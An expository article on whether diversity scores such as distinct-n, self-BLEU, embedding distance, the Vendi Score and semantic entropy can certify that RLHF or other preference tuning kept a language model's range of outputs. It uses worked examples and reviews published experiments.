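# Can Standard Diversity Metrics Show That Preference Tuning Kept a Model's Range?

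## What preference tuning changes and what the usual scores measure

Preference tuning trains a language model to produce outputs that people prefer, or that a model of their judgements rates highly. It is much of what makes assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude useful. It can also narrow the range of what a model produces. Asked the same open question fifty times, a tuned model may give fifty differently worded answers that make the same two or three points. Researchers call a severe case "mode collapse". Developers who want to show that their model doesn't have this problem often report a single diversity score, which a program computes from a set of sampled outputs. Whether the score supports that claim depends on how the training changes the outputs and what the score measures.

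### From base model to assistant

A base model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one). For any prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and repeated sampling produces different texts. This probability distribution is wide because the training text comes from millions of writers. Many of the continuations are useless to a person who wants an answer. For example, the model may follow a question with another question or an advertisement.

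Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers collect example answers and train the model to imitate them, which moves probability toward texts that look like answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then works from comparisons. People read two answers to one prompt and mark the better one, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and expresses its prediction as a number. The language model generates answers, and the training shifts probability toward those with a high reward. Developers also subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the model as it stood before this stage. For a prompt x and an answer y, the quantity to maximise, on average over the model's own answers, is

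r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

where r is the reward, π the probability under the model in training, π₀ the probability under the reference model, and β the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. It uses the preference pairs to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference model. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned reward with an automatic check, such as whether the final number is right or whether a program passes its tests. The check uses no human preferences, but the concern about lost diversity still applies, and *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR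 via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) examines it.

The mathematics of the penalised objective gives a reason to expect narrowing. Its exact solution makes π(y | x) proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Reward models commonly follow the Bradley–Terry rule, under which a reward gap of 1 means that about 73% of comparisons favour the higher-rated answer. Suppose the reference model has only two answers to a prompt, produces them equally often, and has that gap between them. At β = 1 the solution gives them 73% and 27%, the same split as in the comparisons. At β = 0.1 the odds in favour of the higher-rated answer become e¹⁰, or roughly 22,000 to one. Training that works as intended can therefore turn a moderate majority preference into near-exclusion of the other answer. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the method, accordingly lists low entropy among the traits of RLHF models, meaning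 that their distributions lean toward the likelier answers.

Preference tuning is meant to remove some variety. A model should name the same capital of France every time, for example. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) sorts tasks by whether answers should be consistent, as for factual accuracy and safety, or varied, as for creative work and the fair representation of social groups. One prompt can involve several of these aims. On a question about managing severe chronic pain, Dhingra wants the model to be consistent about drug interactions and dangerous doses but to suggest a variety of treatments. Even on a factual or programming task, where differences in the result are errors, differences in phrasing are harmless. A fall in a diversity score may therefore reflect an improvement, and a developer has to say which variation was worth keeping before a score can show that the model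 kept it.

### Variety, balance and disparity

A model's range for a prompt is the set of meaningfully different outputs it can produce, together with how often it produces each. Counting different outputs requires a category, and the right category depends on the use: an idea in brainstorming, a solution strategy in mathematics, a viewpoint in politics, or a sentence pattern in prose. Range also depends on how the model is prompted. The default range is what the model produces on a neutral prompt, and the steerable range is what it can produce when a user requests a particular perspective or approach. Training can damage either one without damaging the other.

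Range has three components. Variety is the number of categories that appear. Balance is how evenly the outputs fall across them. Disparity is how different the categories are from one another. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) takes these components from a scheme that Stirling published in 2007 to unite definitions from ecology, economics and technology studies.

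A hundred answers about tax policy might contain four positions: raise taxes, cut them, leave them alone, or shift them from income to land. If each position has 25 answers, variety is four and balance is perfect. If the split becomes 70, 10, 10 and 10, variety is still four but balance has dropped. The drop can be measured with an effective number, the exponential of the entropy, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of category i. It gives the number of equally common categories that would have the same entropy, which is 4.0 for the even split and about 2.6 for the uneven one. Neither figure reflects disparity, so four slightly different sizes of tax increase, at 25 answers each, would also give 4.0.

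### Counting words

The most familiar score for text is distinct-n:

distinct-n = (number of different n-word sequences) ÷ (total number of n-word sequences)

*A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) brought this ratio into dialogue research because conversation models kept giving safe replies. On film dialogue, four stock phrases such as "I don't know" made up 32% of the baseline model's responses. The paper's version divides by the number of words even when counting two-word sequences, unlike the version above, which is now in common use. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (Liu, Sabour and colleagues, 2022) points out that psychologists had applied the same ratio to children's speech in the 1940s and encountered its main defect. Every additional word raises the denominator, but only a new word raises the numerator,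 so longer texts score lower even when the underlying distribution of words is the same.

Liu and colleagues corrected for this with expectation-adjusted distinct, or EAD. They divide by the number of different words that a text of the same length would contain, on average, if every word in the vocabulary were equally likely. In C draws from a vocabulary of V words, a given word fails to appear with probability ((V − 1)/V)^C. With N different words observed, the score is

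EAD = N ÷ ( V · [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C] )

For a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, the size Liu and colleagues used in their simulation, the expected number of different tokens is 99.8 in a text of 100 tokens and about 29,400 in a text of 100,000. The correction therefore matters for large pooled samples but hardly at all for a few sentences. It brought the score closer to human ratings of diversity, though EAD still fell with length on Twitter text.

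Self-BLEU looks at overlap instead. BLEU is a score from machine translation that counts the word sequences a translation shares with human reference translations. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, a benchmarking platform for text generators, turned it inward to detect mode collapse in generative adversarial networks, an older family of models prone to producing near-copies of a few samples. Each output in turn plays the translation, and all the others serve as references. For a set S of M outputs, *Story Generation from Visual Inputs* (2024) gives the formula as

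self-BLEU = (1/M) · Σ BLEU(sᵢ, S without sᵢ)

A high self-BLEU means low diversity, the reverse of the other scores.

A pair of very short answers is enough to show what all of these have in common. "Taxes should rise" and "Government must collect more" express one view in seven different words, so distinct-1 is 7/7 = 1.0. "Taxes should rise" and "Taxes should fall" express opposed views, but they use only four different words out of six, so distinct-1 is 4/6 = 0.67. The score puts two statements of one view above two statements that contradict each other. Neither longer sequences, nor the length correction, nor self-BLEU changes the order:

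| Score | One view, different words | Opposed views, shared words |
|---|---|---|
| distinct-1 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| distinct-2 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| EAD (single words, V = 30,522) | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| self-BLEU (one- and two-word sequences; lower means more diverse) | 0.00 | 0.58 |

The sentences are artificial, but the cause of the reversal is general. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) observe that scores built on word sequences respond by design to form rather than meaning.

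### Measuring distances

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, image or motion so that similar items lie close together. Once outputs have embeddings e₁ to eₙ, the obvious score is the average distance between two of them:

mean pairwise distance = 2/(n(n − 1)) · Σ d(eᵢ, eⱼ), over all pairs with i < j

Tevet and Berant generalised the idea. They turn any measure of similarity between two sentences into a diversity score by averaging it over all pairs and reversing the sign. Mean pairwise distance is the most common embedding-based diversity score for text.

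It has a simple interpretation when the embeddings have length 1 and the distance is cosine distance, d(eᵢ, eⱼ) = 1 − eᵢ·eⱼ. Write μ for the mean of the embeddings and average over all n² ordered pairs, including each item's pair with itself:

(1/n²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (1 − eᵢ·eⱼ) = 1 − μ·μ = 1 − ‖μ‖²

The variance of the embeddings, their average squared distance from the mean, comes out the same:

(1/n) · Σᵢ ‖eᵢ − μ‖² = (1/n) · Σᵢ ‖eᵢ‖² − ‖μ‖² = 1 − ‖μ‖²

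Dropping the self-pairs multiplies the result by n/(n − 1), which is close to 1 in a large sample. So the score depends only on the length of the set's mean vector, which is a poor guide to the number of groups. If the outputs form k equally large groups whose embeddings are identical within a group and at right angles between groups, then ‖μ‖² = 1/k and the score is 1 − 1/k. The score is 0.5 for two groups, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight, so a model that drops from eight groups to four loses half its variety, but its score falls by only 0.125.

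This flattening was one motive for the Vendi Score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted from the effective number of species in ecology. The user chooses a similarity function that equals 1 for identical items and fills an n × n matrix K with the similarities between outputs. With λ₁ to λₙ as the eigenvalues of K/n, which are non-negative and sum to 1,

Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

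The result is n when all the outputs are completely dissimilar and 1 when they are all the same. In the example with k groups it equals k, so it halves when the number of groups halves. Variants of the formula, which differ in their order, weight rare items differently. For measuring diversity, the follow-up paper *Cousins of the Vendi Score* (2023) recommends low orders, because they are more sensitive to rare items. It recommends the infinite order for detecting duplicates.

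An effective number is easier to interpret than an average distance, but it can be the same for sets that lack diversity in different ways. Two texts with a similarity of 0.8 give eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and a Vendi Score of 1.38. A hundred texts that split 90 to 10 between two completely dissimilar messages give the same two non-zero eigenvalues and the same score. The score therefore does not distinguish the low disparity of the first set from the poor balance of the second. It also depends on the similarity function. When Su and colleagues put texts on different topics through an embedding model built to capture writing style, the diversity scores did not reflect the differences in topic.

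Researchers who generate human motion use a relative of mean pairwise distance under the name multimodality, which has nothing to do with mixing text, images and sound. An early use is *Dancing to Music* (2019), a system that produces dances for a piece of music, and *Dance Revolution* (2020) computes the score from five dances for each of 60 music clips. *Action2Motion* (2020), which generates movements for a named action such as "warm up", gives an explicit formula. For each of C actions it draws two random subsets of S motions, pairs them off, and averages the distance between their feature vectors v and v′:

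multimodality = 1/(C · S) · Σ Σ ‖v − v′‖, over all actions and all pairs

Here S = 20, and the features come from a network trained to recognise actions. A score counts as better when it is closer to that of real human motion, whether higher or lower. This is sensible because unrealistic motion can score higher than real motion. On one dataset, real motion scored 2.72, while a variant of the paper's system that tended to produce skeletons with changing bone lengths scored 5.00.

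### Grouping answers by meaning

Semantic entropy tries to remove wording from the calculation. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, sample several answers to a question and put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, that is, if a reader could infer either from the other given the question. A language model trained on such inferences makes the decision, and on two question-answering datasets it matched hand labels in 92.7% and 95.5% of cases. The probability of a meaning c is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in its group, and the score for a question x is

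semantic entropy = −Σ p(c | x) log p(c | x), over all meanings c

In their example, a model is asked for the capital of France. If it answers "Paris", "Rome" and "London" with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", ordinary entropy stays at 0.94, but semantic entropy drops to 0.33 because "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing.

Kuhn and colleagues built semantic entropy to estimate uncertainty, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used it to detect confabulations, which are arbitrary and incorrect answers. In that use, a high value warns that the model may be confabulating, whereas a developer who reports a high value as evidence of range treats it as a good result.

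The grouping also doesn't measure disparity. If two outputs have a similarity of 1 when they share a meaning and 0 when they don't, the Vendi Score becomes the exponential of the entropy of the group shares, and a proposal to cut taxes by 1% is as far from a 2% cut as from abolishing taxation. Two-way entailment is also a strict test. "Government must collect more" does not strictly entail "Taxes should rise", because a government could collect more by enforcing the existing rates. A classifier that applied the rule exactly would put those sentences in separate groups and give both tax pairs the same score.

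### The first systematic measurement of RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) provided the first systematic evidence that RLHF lowers diversity scores, in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained LLaMA 7B, an open base model, to summarise Reddit posts and, separately, to follow instructions. They mainly compared the model after SFT with the model after RLHF. A third system, best-of-16, drew 16 answers from the SFT model and returned the one with the highest reward.

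To measure diversity, Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts, scored each set of 16 and averaged the results. One score was EAD, another was based on distances between Sentence-BERT embeddings, and the third was based on whether the summaries entail or contradict one another. RLHF scored far below SFT on EAD and the embedding score, but the entailment score showed no meaningful difference. They then pooled single summaries of different posts to see whether the model drifted toward one style whatever the input. RLHF was again lower on the first two scores, but by a much smaller margin. Best-of-16 matched or exceeded SFT on the pooled summaries, so selection by the reward model could not by itself explain the drop.

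They also tried a stronger KL penalty, which in theory keeps the model closer to the more diverse model it started from. Performance fell, as they expected, but the diversity of summaries of a single post fell too. Evidently, the exact solution of the training objective doesn't fully predict what training does in practice.

The study cannot settle how much range the RLHF model lost. Several summaries of one post ought to agree in content, and Tevet and Berant left summarisation out of their tests because diversity there is not necessarily desirable. Variety would matter more in instruction following, but initial experiments there showed no meaningful differences. Kirk and colleagues suspected the scores were at fault, because they suit short outputs, most of them vary with length, and RLHF models tend to write more. The study also used the SFT model as its reference, so it does not show what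 SFT had already removed from the base model. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* follows every training stage and finds that SFT and reward-based training affect diversity differently, depending on whether it is measured in single-token predictions or in complete outputs.

### What it would take to certify range

A developer who ran only the entailment score on those summaries could have reported that RLHF did not reduce diversity, while one who ran only EAD could have reported a large loss. A score can be useful without being able to certify that a model kept its range. For certification, the developer fixes a category, a reference model and a tolerable loss, and every tuned model that has lost more than this must score below the passing mark. A low score for a model with its range intact is a false alarm and leads to some needless checking, but a high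 score after a real loss makes the certificate false.

Evidence that a score tracks diversity in general does not meet this condition. Tevet and Berant test a score by producing sets of text at known levels of diversity and computing the rank correlation between the score and the level. This is a sensible test of whether the score responds to diversity at all, but a correlation summarises many sets, so a score can correlate well with diversity and still miss a loss of range in a particular case. Preference tuning is likely to produce such cases because it changes wording, length and content together, and a gain in one can hide a loss in another. The components of range (variety, balance and disparity) can offset each other in the same way. Su and colleagues examined 21 embedding-based measures and found none that closely followed one component while staying nearly flat on the other two.

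The two tax pairs show that distinct-1 cannot establish whether a model kept its range of viewpoints. The pair with both views scores 0.67 and the pair with only one scores 1.0, so any threshold low enough to pass the model that kept both views also passes the model that lost one.

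## A constructed example: answers disappear while the scores rise

Distinct-1 ranked the tax answers wrongly because it counts words. A score can also mislead when it works from viewpoints and every answer is labelled correctly, as a made-up case shows. A prompt asks how a city should reduce traffic. The reference model gives five kinds of answer, and preference tuning changes their shares:

| Viewpoint | Reference model | Tuned model |
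|---|---|---|
| Expand public transport | 70% | 45% |
| Charge drivers | 15% | 33% |
| Build cycle lanes | 10% | 22% |
| Encourage remote work | 3% | 0% |
| Widen the roads | 2% | 0% |

Let two answers have distance 0 if they share a viewpoint and 1 if they don't. Mean pairwise distance is then the probability that two independent answers differ in viewpoint, 1 − Σ pᵢ². It rises from 0.476 to 0.640, although two of the five viewpoints have disappeared. Entropy also rises, from 0.948 to 1.058 nats (using natural logarithms), as does the effective number of viewpoints, from 2.58 to 2.88. Semantic entropy would show the same increase if its groups matched the viewpoints, and so would the Vendi Score with similarities of 0 and 1.

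This counterexample shows that a high score doesn't guarantee an intact range, even with a good embedding and a careful judge. It doesn't show how often real tuning produces such a case. The scores do reflect a real change, since the tuned model spreads its answers more evenly over the viewpoints it still gives.

### Why rare viewpoints count for so little

We can split the change into two steps. The first removes the two rare viewpoints and adds their five percentage points to public transport, so that the shares are 75, 15 and 10. This lowers mean pairwise distance by 0.071 and entropy by 0.217. The second evens out the shares to 45, 33 and 22, which raises mean pairwise distance by 0.235 and entropy by 0.328. Both scores rise overall because the gain from evening out the shares is larger than the loss from removing the viewpoints.

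In an average over pairs, a viewpoint's weight depends on how often it occurs. Only 3.9% of the reference model's pairs combine an answer about wider roads with an answer of another kind, so that viewpoint can't affect the average much. A tuned model with two viewpoints, split 50/50, would score 0.500, which is still higher than the reference model's 0.476. Entropy would show that larger loss, because it can't exceed 0.693 nats with two viewpoints.

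Ecologists have a family of effective numbers that makes the difference explicit. For an order q other than 1, the formula is

D = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

Order 0 counts the categories, and the limit at order 1 is the effective number used so far. Order 2 is 1/Σ pᵢ², which *Distance-Based Functional Diversity Measures and Their Decomposition* says "strongly discounts rare species". When the distance between any two different categories is 1, mean pairwise distance is 1 minus the reciprocal of the order-2 number, so it also gives rare categories little weight.

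| Effective number of viewpoints | Reference model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Order 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Order 1 | 2.58 | 2.88 |
| Order 2 | 1.91 | 2.78 |

When some answers are farther apart than others, the mean distance can also rise after an answer disappears. Suppose three equally common positions on a tax lie at 0, 0.5 and 1 on a line. The mean distance, including pairs of answers with the same position, is 0.444. If the middle position vanishes and the two extremes take half the answers each, the mean rises to 0.5. *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) gives a similar example with 16 points in a unit square. Placing four points on each corner produces the highest possible average distance, 0.91, while an even four-by-four grid gets 0.71.

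Mironov and Prokhorenkova propose that a diversity score should rise when distances between items grow, fall when a duplicate replaces a distinct item, and change continuously with the distances. None of the existing scores they examined meets all three conditions. The Vendi Score fails the first. In their example with three points on a circle, it drops from 1.941 to 1.916 when one point moves further from the other two.

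### New wording can make up for lost viewpoints

So far, all answers with the same viewpoint have counted as identical. Real embeddings also register differences in wording, examples and tone. The variance of a set of embeddings, which equals mean pairwise distance under the conditions given earlier, splits exactly into two parts:

total spread = Σ pₖ · (spread within category k) + Σ pₖ · ‖μₖ − μ‖²

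Here μₖ is the average embedding of category k, and μ is the average of the whole set. The first part is the spread within categories, and the second is the spread between them.

In another made-up pair, the reference model has a spread of 0.10 within viewpoints and 0.20 between them, and the tuned model has 0.25 within and 0.05 between. Both total 0.30, so no threshold on the total can separate the models, even though the tuned model has lost three quarters of the spread between viewpoints. These figures fit a reference model that splits its answers 50/50 between two viewpoints and a tuned model that splits them 92/8 but varies its wording more within each, provided the angle between the viewpoints' average embeddings stays the same. Training that targets surface variety encourages this kind of substitution, and *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) found that such training did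 not preserve the range of approaches in mathematics.

A different sum caused a similar problem in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), which counts the different verified solutions among eight samples. The average count equals the chance of getting any correct solution plus the average number of different solutions beyond the first. After RLVR, the second part fell by 98–99% on average for the smallest model and by 42–72% for larger ones. The total could still rise when the chance of getting a correct solution increased by more than the second part fell.

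Scores built to measure coverage solve part of this problem. *How Much Space Has Been Explored?* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2021) proposes #Circles, a score for how much of the space of possible drugs a set of molecules covers. It is the size of the largest subset in which every two items are further apart than a threshold t. On 10,000 compounds from 50 classes of biological activity, #Circles tracked the number of classes in a sample better than mean pairwise distance did. In the traffic example it would fall from 5 to 3, provided that t is larger than the distances within a viewpoint and smaller than those between viewpoints. Choosing t therefore amounts to deciding what counts as a category. Computing the score exactly also becomes impractical for large sets.

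*Geometric Kernel Diversity* (Ban, Roh and colleagues, 2026) presents a score that avoids the computational problem for points in Euclidean space. The score meets all three of Mironov and Prokhorenkova's conditions there, and a randomised algorithm can approximate it efficiently. Losing a distinct point always lowers the score, but adding any new point raises it, including a paraphrase with a slightly different embedding. Enough rewording could therefore still offset the loss of a viewpoint.

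### What a sample can miss

Even a perfect count of categories covers only the sampled answers. An answer with probability p is absent from N independent samples with probability (1 − p)^N. For the 2% viewpoint and 16 samples, this is 0.98¹⁶ = 0.72. Both rare viewpoints are absent with probability 0.95¹⁶ = 0.44. In almost half of such audits, the reference model would appear to have at most three viewpoints, and the tuned model would appear to have lost nothing.

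Seeing the 2% viewpoint at least once with 95% probability takes about 149 samples, since ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 = 148.3. But 16 samples per prompt is a common choice. Kirk and colleagues used 16, and *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) did too, with 500 prompts. Many prompts can make up for few samples per prompt if the loss is systematic. If every one of 500 prompts had a 2% viewpoint, the reference model would produce about 160 such answers in all, and a tuned model that produced none would stand out. Someone would have to label the answers to find this, because averaging 500 diversity scores would not reveal the difference.

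The same arithmetic limits claims that a model has lost a viewpoint. A viewpoint with a 17% share has a 5% chance of being absent from 16 samples, so its absence doesn't establish that the model can no longer produce it. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* therefore claims only that the sampled solutions are concentrated, not that unobserved ones have zero probability. Statistical estimators of unseen categories can help, but they require their own assumptions.

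### How training can remove an answer

In the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, β is the weight of the penalty. Some papers, such as Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, use β for the inverse of that weight, so a large β there means weak regularisation. Dividing the solution for one answer by the solution for another gives

π(y₁ | x)/π(y₂ | x) = [π₀(y₁ | x)/π₀(y₂ | x)] · exp((r₁ − r₂)/β)

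A reward gap of 0.3 is small, since under the Bradley–Terry rule the higher-rated answer is preferred in only about 57% of comparisons. At β = 0.1, the exponential is e^(0.3/0.1) = e³, or about 20, so two answers that started at 50/50 end at about 95/5. An answer that started at 2%, with every alternative rated 0.3 higher, ends at about 0.1%. It would then take roughly 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once.

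The formula can also produce the traffic example if all answers with the same viewpoint earn the same reward. The reward is 0.123 higher for charges and cycle lanes than for public transport, and 0.5 lower for remote work and wider roads. At β = 0.1 the shares become 45%, 33%, 22%, 0.013% and 0.009%. These rewards correspond to raters with mild preferences, who choose charges over public transport in 53% of comparisons and public transport over wider roads in 62%.

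Answers that share a viewpoint usually earn different rewards. The viewpoint's new share is then proportional to its old share times the average of exp(r/β) over its answers, so a few highly rated answers can keep a viewpoint from disappearing. Dierking and colleagues derive a bound for the case where every answer expressing one viewpoint earns at least Δ more than every answer expressing the other. In the notation used here, the odds in favour of the first viewpoint then grow by a factor of at least exp(Δ/β). The bound does not apply if the rewards overlap.

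Slocum and colleagues express the effect in terms of the raters. Suppose a share p of them prefers y to y′. A reward model that fits these preferences exactly makes exp(r(y)) proportional to p, and substituting this into the solution gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · p^(1/β)

For β between 0.01 and 0.1, the range they report as typical, training raises the preference share to a power between 10 and 100. With equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1, an 80/20 split among raters becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001% in the trained model. The proposition assumes two possible answers, an exactly fitted reward model and training that reaches the optimum. A version for more answers also assumes that preferences follow the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings.

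Slocum and colleagues attribute the collapse to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising expected reward and holds that the penalty only counteracts the collapse. The formula supports the second account, because as β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the highest-rated answer. Slocum and colleagues' stronger point is that β both rewards entropy and ties the model to the reference. They give entropy its own weight, α, and the exponent on p becomes 1/α. In tests on mathematics problems, ordinary DPO did best on the easy and medium ones. Their method did best on the hard ones when the model had many attempts, since less likely approaches are most useful when the likely ones fail.

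GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the objective specifies a collapsed target, whichever algorithm is used to optimize it. This holds under two sets of conditions. In the first, good answers have different rewards and the KL penalty is weak. At β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-reward answer by e¹⁰⁰. In the second, good answers have equal rewards, as in RLVR, but very different reference probabilities. The multiplier is then 1 at any β, so training leaves a rare correct answer just as rare relative to the other correct answers, but doesn't make the imbalance worse.

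*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because every answer the reference model can give keeps a nonzero probability. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite conclusion of GX-Chen and colleagues, who ask for all high-reward answers to have a high probability. Someone who reads a few dozen outputs is very unlikely to see an answer with a share of 0.009%.

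Actual training can also go beyond its target. GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded a small language model equally for answering "1" or "2". In all but one run with the ordinary objective, the model settled on a single answer. In most runs this was "1", which the base model favoured. But the exact solution would have kept the base model's ratio of answers in every run, so it can't explain the runs that ended on "2". The formula also leaves out SFT. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) finds much of the loss at that stage.

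GX-Chen and colleagues measured these scores on creative questions after real training of this kind. They trained a chat model against a reward model with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. EAD rose from 0.413 to 0.497, the embedding score fell from 0.220 to 0.193, and the count of functionally distinct answers barely changed, from 4.01 to 3.96. They also tried a modified reward that gives a bonus to good but improbable answers. One version raised the count to 4.62, but its embedding score was also 0.193. The embedding score therefore did not separate the model with the most distinct answers from one that had gained none.

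## Tests on text sets whose diversity was known in advance

When two scores disagree about a tuned model, as EAD and the embedding score did in the experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues, we can't tell from the scores alone which to believe. Several groups have therefore tested diversity scores on sets of text that they built to be more or less diverse. A score passes if it ranks the sets correctly by diversity.

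### Five ideas, or one idea five times

Tevet and Berant used three writing tasks: ending a four-sentence story, replying to a Reddit comment, and completing a sentence from its first three words. For their content test, ConTest, crowd workers wrote five answers to each prompt and made them as different as they could in content and structure. Each worker then picked one of their answers and rephrased it five times without changing its content. Each task has 100 sets of different answers and 100 sets of paraphrases.

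Other workers rated the diversity of each set from 1 to 5, with ten ratings per set. Tevet and Berant then looked for the threshold on each score that best separated the two groups. Human ratings correctly classified 95% of the story sets, 81% of the reply sets and 89% of the sentence completions. A score based on distances between Sentence-BERT embeddings correctly classified 90%, 79% and 81%, and distinct-n correctly classified 77%, 67% and 68%. Guessing would give 50% for each. These results are best cases, since they fitted each threshold to the same sets it classified.

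A second test, DecTest, reversed the order. Language models wrote these sets at known sampling temperatures. Raising the temperature makes a model more likely to choose unlikely words. Distinct-n had a rank correlation of 0.76 to 0.91 with temperature, while the human ratings had 0.69 to 0.81. Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changes form. In one of their examples, a model at low temperature repeatedly ends a story about a fire next door with "It was a fire". At high temperature it adds "It turned out to be a mechanic", which is new but hardly a different idea about the fire. Researchers still use these sets. *PLDiv* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) tested a new score partly by how well it predicts temperature, which is weak evidence that the score responds to meaning.

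McDiv has 6,000 sets, more than ConTest, and was built in the same way. Workers who wrote five different ideas also tended to use more varied words, so one could still guess the label fairly often from a word count. To remove this clue, Tevet and Berant sorted the sets by distinct-n, cut the list into groups of 40, and drew equal numbers of diverse and paraphrased sets from each group. In the resulting subset of about 3,000, distinct-n carries no information about content. The table gives rank correlations with the label for stories, replies and sentence completions, in that order. With two classes of equal size, a metric that separates them perfectly has a correlation of only about 0.87.

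| Score | All of McDiv | Subset with form matched |
|---|---|---|
| distinct-n | 0.53 / 0.52 / 0.48 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
| BERTScore (compares word embeddings) | 0.60 / 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.33 / 0.35 |
| BERT-STS (trained to rate sentence similarity) | 0.57 / 0.61 / 0.78 | 0.34 / 0.39 / 0.68 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.75 / 0.68 / 0.80 | 0.63 / 0.53 / 0.73 |

All three neural scores had evidently relied on form to some extent. People did better than any of them. On 200 matched sets per task, human ratings reached 0.78, 0.70 and 0.84, compared with 0.68, 0.60 and 0.75 for Sentence-BERT. Preference tuning could create a harder case than this subset. If a tuned model varies its wording more but expresses fewer ideas, reliance on form would push a score up when it should fall.

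In a pilot study, Tevet and Berant found that people give a diverse set a low diversity rating when its quality is low. They therefore asked workers in the main study to rate the quality of one answer first, and then to ignore quality when rating diversity. A base model usually writes worse answers than its tuned version, so raters without such instructions would underrate the base model's range and miss part of the range lost in tuning.

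The pilot also showed that people struggle with sets of more than ten answers. Asking them about one aspect of diversity at a time helped little. On the Reddit task, ratings of form alone still correlated at 0.56 with the content label, although the workers had tried to vary form equally in both groups.

### Correcting for length

Liu and colleagues compared EAD, their length-corrected version of distinct-1, with human ratings of ten dialogue systems. Workers rated 100 sets of 15 replies from each system. For systems trained on everyday conversations, the rank correlation with the ratings was 0.42 for distinct-1 and 0.62 for EAD. For systems trained on film subtitles, it rose only from 0.62 to 0.65. Two of the systems had the same distinct-1, 2.35%, but the one that wrote longer replies had the higher EAD and the higher human rating.

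Each correlation rests on only ten points, one per system. Liu and colleagues told the raters to judge lexical diversity, meaning the use of many different words, and to allow for sentence length. They then dropped workers whose ratings agreed too little with the average. The raters were looking for the property that EAD is meant to measure, so the result supports EAD as a measure of word variety but is not evidence that it measures diversity of ideas or viewpoints.

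### A language model as the rater

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) replaced most of the human raters with GPT-4o. In the main task, a model receives a few concepts, such as "dog", "walk" and "park", and writes a plausible sentence that contains them all. Three language models wrote four sentences for each of 1,497 lists of concepts. The researchers then made less diverse sets by swapping in paraphrases, and low-quality sets by asking for nonsense or shuffling the words.

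GPT-4o was unreliable at choosing the more diverse of two sets, picking the second in 87% of cases even though the researchers had shuffled the order. They therefore had it rate each set from 1 to 5, averaged five ratings per set, and discarded pairs whose averages differed by less than 0.5. On 70 pairs of well-formed sets, its preferences matched those of five trained annotators 80.6% of the time on average. The annotators agreed only moderately with each other, with a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement.

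Zhang and colleagues tested how often each of 12 scores agreed with GPT-4o on which of two sets was more diverse. For sentences by GPT-4-turbo, self-BLEU on three-word sequences agreed in 48.4% of pairs overall, distinct-4 in 64.0%, mean pairwise distance in 76.9%, and a Vendi Score computed from embeddings in 80.7%. Self-BLEU agreed in 73.5% of pairs of well-formed sets but in only 27.6% of pairs of low-quality sets, because shuffling destroys shared word sequences without adding ideas. The Vendi Score agreed in about 80% of both kinds of pairs.

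Nonsense can still raise embedding scores. Mean pairwise distance averaged 26.8 for ordinary sentences and 42.0 for nonsensical ones. The results on low-quality sets also depend on GPT-4o's judgments alone, because the human check covered only well-formed sets, and GPT-4o had been told in its prompt that nonsense does not count as real diversity. On a task that asks why a statement is absurd, the embedding-based Vendi Score agreed with GPT-4o in 77.4% of pairs, barely more than self-BLEU's 77.3%.

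A metric with high agreement can also have a systematic error. The Chamfer distance, the average distance from each text to its nearest neighbour, did about as well as the Vendi Score on the GPT-4-turbo sentences. It averaged 20.1 for four separately written sentences, 3.1 for two sentences with one paraphrase each, and 9.5 for one sentence with two paraphrases plus a separate sentence. The last two sets both contain two messages, but the evenly split set scored much lower because every text in it has a close neighbour, while the lone sentence in the uneven set has none.

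### Varying one component at a time

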